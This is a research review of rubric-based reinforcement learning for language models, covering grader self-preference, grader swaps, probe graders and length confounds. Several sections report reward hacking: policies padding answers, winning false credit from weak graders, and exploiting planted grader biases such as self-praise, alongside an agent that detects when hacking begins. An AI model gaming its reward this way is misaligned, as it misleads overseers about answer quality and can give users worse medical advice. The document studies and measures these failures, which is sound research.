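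Checking criteria one by one reduced self-preference considerably compared with asking a judge to choose between two answers, but it was not clearly better than asking for a single overall score. The rubric arms in *Rubrics as Rewards* therefore weren't obviously better protected against self-preference than the direct-rating arms. On IFEval, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy, but some of it remained. Removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed also reduced it, although this could remove the hardest criteria, which may be the ones worth testing.

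A weak grader can produce a similar-looking bias. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports scores for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench-Hard from three graders: GPT-4.1, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-32B itself. GPT-4.1, which is HealthBench's standard grader and the most accurate of the three, gave the lowest score, 14.7. The paper's explanation is that weaker graders make more errors in the answer's favour. Self-preference could also have contributed, since Qwen3-32B, the weakest grader, was judging its own answers. But Kimi-K2, which isn't a Qwen model, also gave a higher score than GPT-4.1, so grader weakness is probably part of the reason.

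### DR Tulu's grader swap

Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to write the rubrics and grade answers during training in a variant of DR Tulu, but kept the benchmark judges the same. The scores below for the trained policies are from step 1,000.

| | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark judge | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini | Gemini |
| SFT checkpoint | 38.1 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 39.0 |
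| Qwen3-8B writes and grades | 39.7 | 69.2 | 85.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT models write and grade | 42.2 | 70.2 | 85.8 | 40.1 |
| Advantage of GPT models | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On average, using GPT models in training added 1.75 points on the benchmarks with GPT judges and 0.75 on those with Gemini judges. A family effect would produce this pattern, because a policy trained on GPT graders' scores should gain most with GPT judges. But the one-point difference is about as large as the test noise in it, and each version was trained only once.

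The 2.5-point difference on HealthBench is harder to dismiss as noise. When Guan and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds, the 8B policies' HealthBench scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points. With so little variation, single runs of two equally good methods would rarely differ by 2.5 points. But DR Tulu's training may be less stable, since the two branches in its citation-reward test ended 2.0 points apart on HealthBench.

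Even if the difference is real, it has other possible explanations. Qwen3-8B is a much weaker grader than GPT-4.1-mini, and its errors may matter most on health questions, where grading often takes medical knowledge. It also wrote rubrics without the search results that GPT-4.1 could read. Either problem could lower the HealthBench score, regardless of which model judged the answers.

The swap was also incomplete. Qwen3-8B replaced GPT-4.1 as the writer of criteria added during training, but the initial rubrics apparently still came from GPT-4.1-mini, and both policies had also learned from GPT-5's examples. If GPT models have similar preferences about answers, both policies learned some of them, and the swap would understate the effect of model family.

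The pattern looks different when losses are measured as a share of the gain over the SFT checkpoint. The Qwen-graded policy achieved 96% of the GPT-graded policy's gain on SQAv2, about 40% on HealthBench and ResearchQA, and only 9% on DRB. The largest and smallest losses both occurred under Gemini judges. The DRB gains are too small for a reliable percentage, but the contrast with SQAv2 suggests that the type of benchmark matters more than the judge's family. An 8B grader may be good enough at checking whether a passage supports a claim.

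Shao and colleagues conclude that DR Tulu's gains don't come from distilling a stronger proprietary judge, because the policy graded by Qwen3-8B still improved by 4.4 points on average. The individual benchmark scores imply an average gain of 3.9 points, 84% of it from SQAv2. On the other three benchmarks, the policy gained an average of 0.8 points with Qwen3-8B and 2.3 with the GPT models. These results support the conclusion well for citations but much less well for everything else.

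A follow-up could separate a family effect from a better training signal without any new training. A GPT judge and a Gemini judge could each score both policies' answers on all four benchmarks. If the GPT-graded policy's lead on HealthBench shrank when Gemini judged the same answers, part of that lead would be due to the judge's family. If the lead stayed the same, the GPT models probably trained a better policy.

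### The same rubrics with different graders

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the training grader. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, keeping the original rubrics. GPT-4o then judged the results on 100 other questions.

One grader was Qwen3-8B, which wrote a verdict on each criterion. The other four were *probes*. A probe runs a frozen language model on the question, answer and criterion. A small linear classifier then turns the model's internal activations, rather than its written output, into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. The researchers fitted the classifiers for the training runs to GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 answers.

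The agreement score in the table, from 0 to 1, measures how well each type of grader matched GPT-4o's verdicts in a separate test on a fixed set of answers.

| Training grader | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 23.2 | 17.0–30.1 |
| Probe, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.79 | 56.2 | 49.0–63.1 |
| Probe, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.84 | 64.3 | 57.3–70.8 |
| Probe, Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 58.8 | 51.4–65.9 |
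| Probe, Qwen3-8B | 0.86 | 50.6 | 43.2–57.5 |
| Written verdicts, Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 59.4 | 52.3–66.2 |

With identical rubrics, the best and worst trained policies differ by 13.7 points. This gap is larger than most gaps between rubric types in other studies, but it compares the two extremes of five single runs on a small test.

Xie and colleagues emphasize that the 1.7B probe trained a better policy than the 8B model with written verdicts, using less than a tenth of the grading time. The 4.9-point lead is uncertain because the intervals overlap heavily. It may also reflect the probe's closer link to GPT-4o, the final judge. The probe was trained to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts and the 8B grader was not, so any advantage from that training would not cancel out when the two policies are compared.

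However, overlap with the judge didn't guarantee a good policy. The 8B probe had also learned from GPT-4o and agreed with it most closely, yet it trained the worst policy of the five. In a sample of eight groups of answers late in training, this probe gave every answer a reward above 0.95, and the standard deviation of rewards within a group averaged 0.0005. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so it may have scaled meaningless differences up to advantages of normal size. The 1.7B probe's rewards varied about 60 times as much.

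Members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe in 72 pairs and the base model in 6. This supports the overall gain but not the ranking of graders, because they didn't compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on written verdicts. The researchers also had GPT-5 regrade a fixed set of answers, and its grades largely agreed with GPT-4o's, but a judge from another company would be a stronger test.

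*Rubrics as Rewards* helps check whether using the same model as grader and judge favours rubrics over direct ratings. Rubrics led by 2.6 points with gpt-4o-mini as the training grader and by an average of 1.9 with the three Qwen graders. If gpt-4o-mini judged all these runs, as it did the main ones, training with a different grader reduced the lead by only 0.7 points on average, far less than the lead varied among the Qwen graders.

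## Whether a higher rubric score means a better answer

A rubric score can rise in two ways without the answer improving. The grader may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria but get worse in respects that the rubric leaves out. Even a judge unrelated to the training grader would miss the second problem, because it checks only what the rubric lists. Both are forms of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns more reward without doing better at what its designers wanted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

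### Credit that stronger graders reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on static per-question rubrics. For medical and science questions separately, they did one run with a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics as the training grader, so any difference between their scores comes from the grading.

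The main measure of false credit is the share of criteria the training grader has just begun to credit that all three panel members reject. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In the weak medical run, the training grader's scores rose until the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth in false credit under the weak grader.

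The graders made three kinds of error about equally often. They treated a compound requirement as met when the answer met only part of it, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong grader made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as judge, followed the same pattern as the panel's judgments. The weak medical run rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the gain, but by their published scores it is 19%. The strong run ended at 31.6, so the same rubrics produced policies 3.9 points apart. That gap is larger than most of the differences between kinds of rubric in other studies, though each configuration was run only once.

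The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it didn't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes fewer resources than a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the checkpoint the panel rated best.

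### Planting a bias in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which weaknesses a grader has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known ones. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received its normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader found a chosen feature in the answer. They tried four features on each of two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which hacking began and the HealthBench scores of the policies trained on HealthBench.

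| Planted bias | Start on VerInstruct | Start on HealthBench | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 116 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessing phrases | No hacking | 68 | 43.2 |
| Fixed layout | 301 | No hacking | – |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8, so self-praise left the policy worse than before training. Self-praise was the most harmful bias and the slowest to appear, so a 300-step experiment with this setup would have missed it. Features that often accompanied good answers early in training appeared sooner, probably because GRPO reinforced them along with the good answers.

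Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the point where hacking begins, without access to the separate bonus. It detected all six cases, with a total error of 120 steps, 82 of them in the fixed-layout run, where the change was gradual. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six with each of the models tried, but its total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that read samples at fixed intervals missed three. The comparison covers only runs that contained hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Real graders may also have several weaker biases at once, which would be harder to find.

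### Comparing answers without a rubric

A better grader reduces false credit, but it can't correct for what the rubric omits. To measure this second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the final answers from the strong medical run with the starting model's answers. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions, and repeated the comparison on HealthBench:

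| Rating without a rubric | Test questions, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. The panel reached a majority both with and without the rubric in 718 conversations. It preferred the trained policy in 68% of these when it used the rubric, and the starting model in 57% when it didn't.

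However, the instructions for the comparison without a rubric told the judges to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a short, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counts false claims, so an answer with twice as many claims can score lower even if the same share of them is true. Some of the apparent decline in accuracy may just reflect longer answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the criteria reward. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from their rubrics. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carry 90.2% of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content, carry 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. On HealthBench, the shares are 76.1% and 22.5%. The imbalance is understandable, since a rubric writer can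 list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every way it could mislead.

During training, the policy's success on presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on absence-based ones fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given question, longer answers tended to meet more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was almost unrelated to how many absence-based criteria they met. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also contained more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. These correlations are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it, because no run changed the balance of criteria.

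### Coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another possible cause, the rule for adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on static medical rubrics and evaluated them on two sets of HealthBench criteria. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on the consensus criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for instance by clearly stating an emergency referral. Physicians wrote the consensus criteria, and the researchers kept them out of training, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the answers on both sets.

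The scores below are for the 4B policy, averaged over three training runs per arm.

| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
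| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

With the usual weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28.1. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that a long answer not obscure an emergency referral.

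A weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missing important one. Suppose a rubric for the fever question has six equally weighted criteria. Three are about urgency: the answer asks the baby's age, says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care, and puts that advice near the start. The other three are about fluids, clothing and taking a temperature. An answer that asks the age and covers all the home care but never mentions urgent care scores 4/6, or 0.67, while an answer that meets only the three urgency criteria scores 0.50.

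The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria as two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets everything in it:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *q* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 otherwise, *I*<sub>k</sub> is the set of criteria in group *k*, and *w*<sub>k</sub> is their total weight. With grouping, the first answer in the fever example gets nothing for asking the age, and both answers score 0.50. The second answer doesn't move ahead because the group scores are still added together. Each ProRubric group also has a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

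The clearest evidence that the aggregation rule matters comes from the arms that kept the original criteria unchanged. Grouping those criteria raised appropriateness by 8.9 points over the weighted sum, and letting the grader read the whole list and give one rating raised it by 10.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* calls this second method implicit aggregation and found a 1.5-point lead for it on HealthBench, which could have been noise. The 10.7-point gain, from three runs per arm, is much stronger support for the method.

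The model trained with ProRubric still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers selected for their high rubric scores did better, scoring 66.3 with about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric, but it lowered scores on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science. It may therefore be safer to use rubrics to choose medical answers for a model to imitate than to use them as a reward.

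The size of the measured decline depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers and by 19 when GPT-5.6-luna did, but by only 8 when the judge was a model from the same family as the training grader. On a separate set of HealthBench answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, on a scale where the average physician scores 0.65.

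Judges without a rubric disagreed even more. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained with a weighted sum in 66% of the pairs where it chose a winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model almost every time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model 90% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length. Judges still have preferences without a rubric, which also limits what Mahmoud and colleagues' panel can establish.

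### From a generated rubric to an expert's

If a model writes the training rubric, a policy could satisfy it perfectly and still miss what an expert would require. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested this by editing answers directly, without training a policy:

1. GPT-5.6-Terra answers a HealthBench question.
2. Another model writes a closed-book rubric for the question.
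3. GPT-5.6-Terra makes the smallest edits it can so that its answer meets every generated criterion.
4. Gemini 3.8 Flash checks the original and edited answers against the physicians' criteria.

The result is the net number of expert criteria gained, as a share of those the original answer failed. Skalnes and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, editing answers to fail every generated criterion and measuring how many expert criteria the edited answers no longer met.

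Across 105 questions, meeting the generated rubric produced a statistically significant gain only when Opus-5 wrote the rubric, and that gain was 11%. Answers did not improve when Qwen3.8-27B wrote it. Answers that failed the generated rubric lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics are more useful for detecting a decline in quality than as targets for improvement.

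Edits to meet the generated rubric changed an average of 78 words, while edits to fail it changed 339 and cut the answers to 42% of their original length. Removing more than half of an answer would make it fail many criteria that require particular content, whatever the generated rubric contained. But the contrast in expert scores remained when the researchers made much smaller edits, each targeting one generated criterion. Editing an answer to meet a criterion it had failed produced no new passes on the expert criteria in 82% to 87% of cases, while editing it to fail a criterion it had met produced no new failures in 47% to 57%.

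Training with closed-book rubrics can still be useful despite these results. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 7B policy trained with such rubrics scored 8.1 points higher on physicians' criteria than one trained with direct ratings. GPT-5.6-Terra already writes much better answers than that policy, so its answers have fewer obvious omissions for a generated rubric to catch. A generated rubric may therefore become less useful as the policy improves, even if the policy's rubric score can keep rising.

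### Answer length as a confound

An answer that covers more points is usually longer, so a comparison between rubrics can partly be a comparison of answer lengths. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score helps show how much this matters, because it estimates how often the judge would prefer an answer if both were equally long. The table gives the advantage of the first kind of training over the second, in percentage points.

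| Comparison on AlpacaEval | Lead | Lead with length control |
|---|---|---|
| Per-question checklists over AI Judge | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Per-question checklists over UltraFeedback | 2.5 | −1.6 |
| Human-written over o3-mini's static rubrics | 6.9 | −0.2 |
| OnlineRubrics over human-written static rubrics | 8.6 | 2.4 |

Controlling for length shrinks every lead by at least half. The policy trained on human-written static rubrics gained 16.4 points without length control, but with it scores 28.0, slightly below the untrained model's 28.2. Length control may be too strict when the extra text is useful, but it shows that rubrics can change the length of answers far more than their quality.

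The standard HealthBench score doesn't correct for answer length, so the comparisons of generic and per-question rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*, DR Tulu and *ARES* don't control for it on that benchmark. Longer answers can't explain why *Health-SCORE*'s selected criteria beat the fixed axes, or why SERPO's evolving rubrics beat static ones, because the higher-scoring system wrote shorter answers in both cases.

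Guan and colleagues subtract a penalty for overlong answers during training. Such a penalty prevents extreme lengths but does not make answers equally long across the experimental arms. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also penalized answers above 4,096 tokens, yet average length still almost quadrupled with the weighted sum as the reward.

The researchers argue that length doesn't cause the fall in appropriateness, because lowering the length limit cut answers by 42% and left the score almost unchanged. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model cut the average length to 4,100 characters and raised appropriateness to 49.3, though it also removed most of the gain in coverage. So length probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a version of ProRubric with partial credit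 for each group scored 36.3 with answers averaging 11,500 characters, almost as long as those from the weighted sum.

Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), after 50 steps of training on experts' criteria for following instructions, a policy's validation answers were 33% shorter, and the number with a perfect rubric score had risen from 21 to 30 out of 81. Instructions often include limits that a longer answer can easily break, while medical questions rarely do.

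### Evolving rubrics and negative criteria

If static rubrics mostly reward answers for including content, a natural remedy is to add negative criteria when the policy starts padding its answers or making things up. DR Tulu's rubric writer has instructions to do this, but none of the four studies of reward hacking tested it. Mahmoud and colleagues used no negative weights in their training rubrics, and they list adding targeted negative criteria and updating the rubrics during training as next steps.

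Adding a criterion against padding may not be enough to prevent it. In a weighted sum, a policy that loses one point for padding but gains two for facts in the extra text still gets a higher reward. And if all eight answers to a question have become three times as long, they all score the same on the padding criterion, so it gives GRPO no training signal and DR Tulu's filter deletes it. A rubric writer who sees only current answers may also not notice that they have all grown.

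Comparing the current model's answers with the starting model's could solve the last problem. OnlineRubrics does this when it uses the starting model as its control. That version scored 31.5 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 30.4 when the control was the model from the previous training step. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be noise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has some indirect evidence from static rubrics:

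- One arm tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave a negative weight to those that asked for needless tests, which were 2.6% of the total. Appropriateness was 25.3, about the same as with the original weights.
- Removing the failure clauses from ProRubric lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. With three runs per arm and this much variation between them, the difference could be chance.
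- Adding one general criterion to every checklist, asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2 without reducing coverage. The researchers caution that this criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' consensus criteria.

The third result suggests that a fixed general criterion could serve some of the purposes for which DR Tulu uses evolving ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an earlier method, RIFL, that adds a fixed set of negative criteria against known tricks. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs exploitable criteria before training begins. Neither of these two approaches needs a rubric writer to catch the problem as it happens.

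Evolving criteria don't necessarily control response length either. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses grew without limit when the researchers removed a separate length penalty. Fan and Yoon checked MetaRubric's progress with a panel of three stronger judges, but those judges also scored answers against a rubric, so they could miss the same omissions.

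No one seems to have compared static and evolving rubrics the way Mahmoud and colleagues compared trained and untrained models. Researchers could train three policies from the same checkpoint: one with persistent criteria only, one with added positive criteria, and one with added positive and negative criteria. Judges from several model families would then compare each policy's answers with the starting model's at equal length, without a rubric, and physicians or subject experts would check a sample. A second test could use Wang and colleagues' planted biases, because the experimenters would know which fault the rubric writer should find and when it began to spread.
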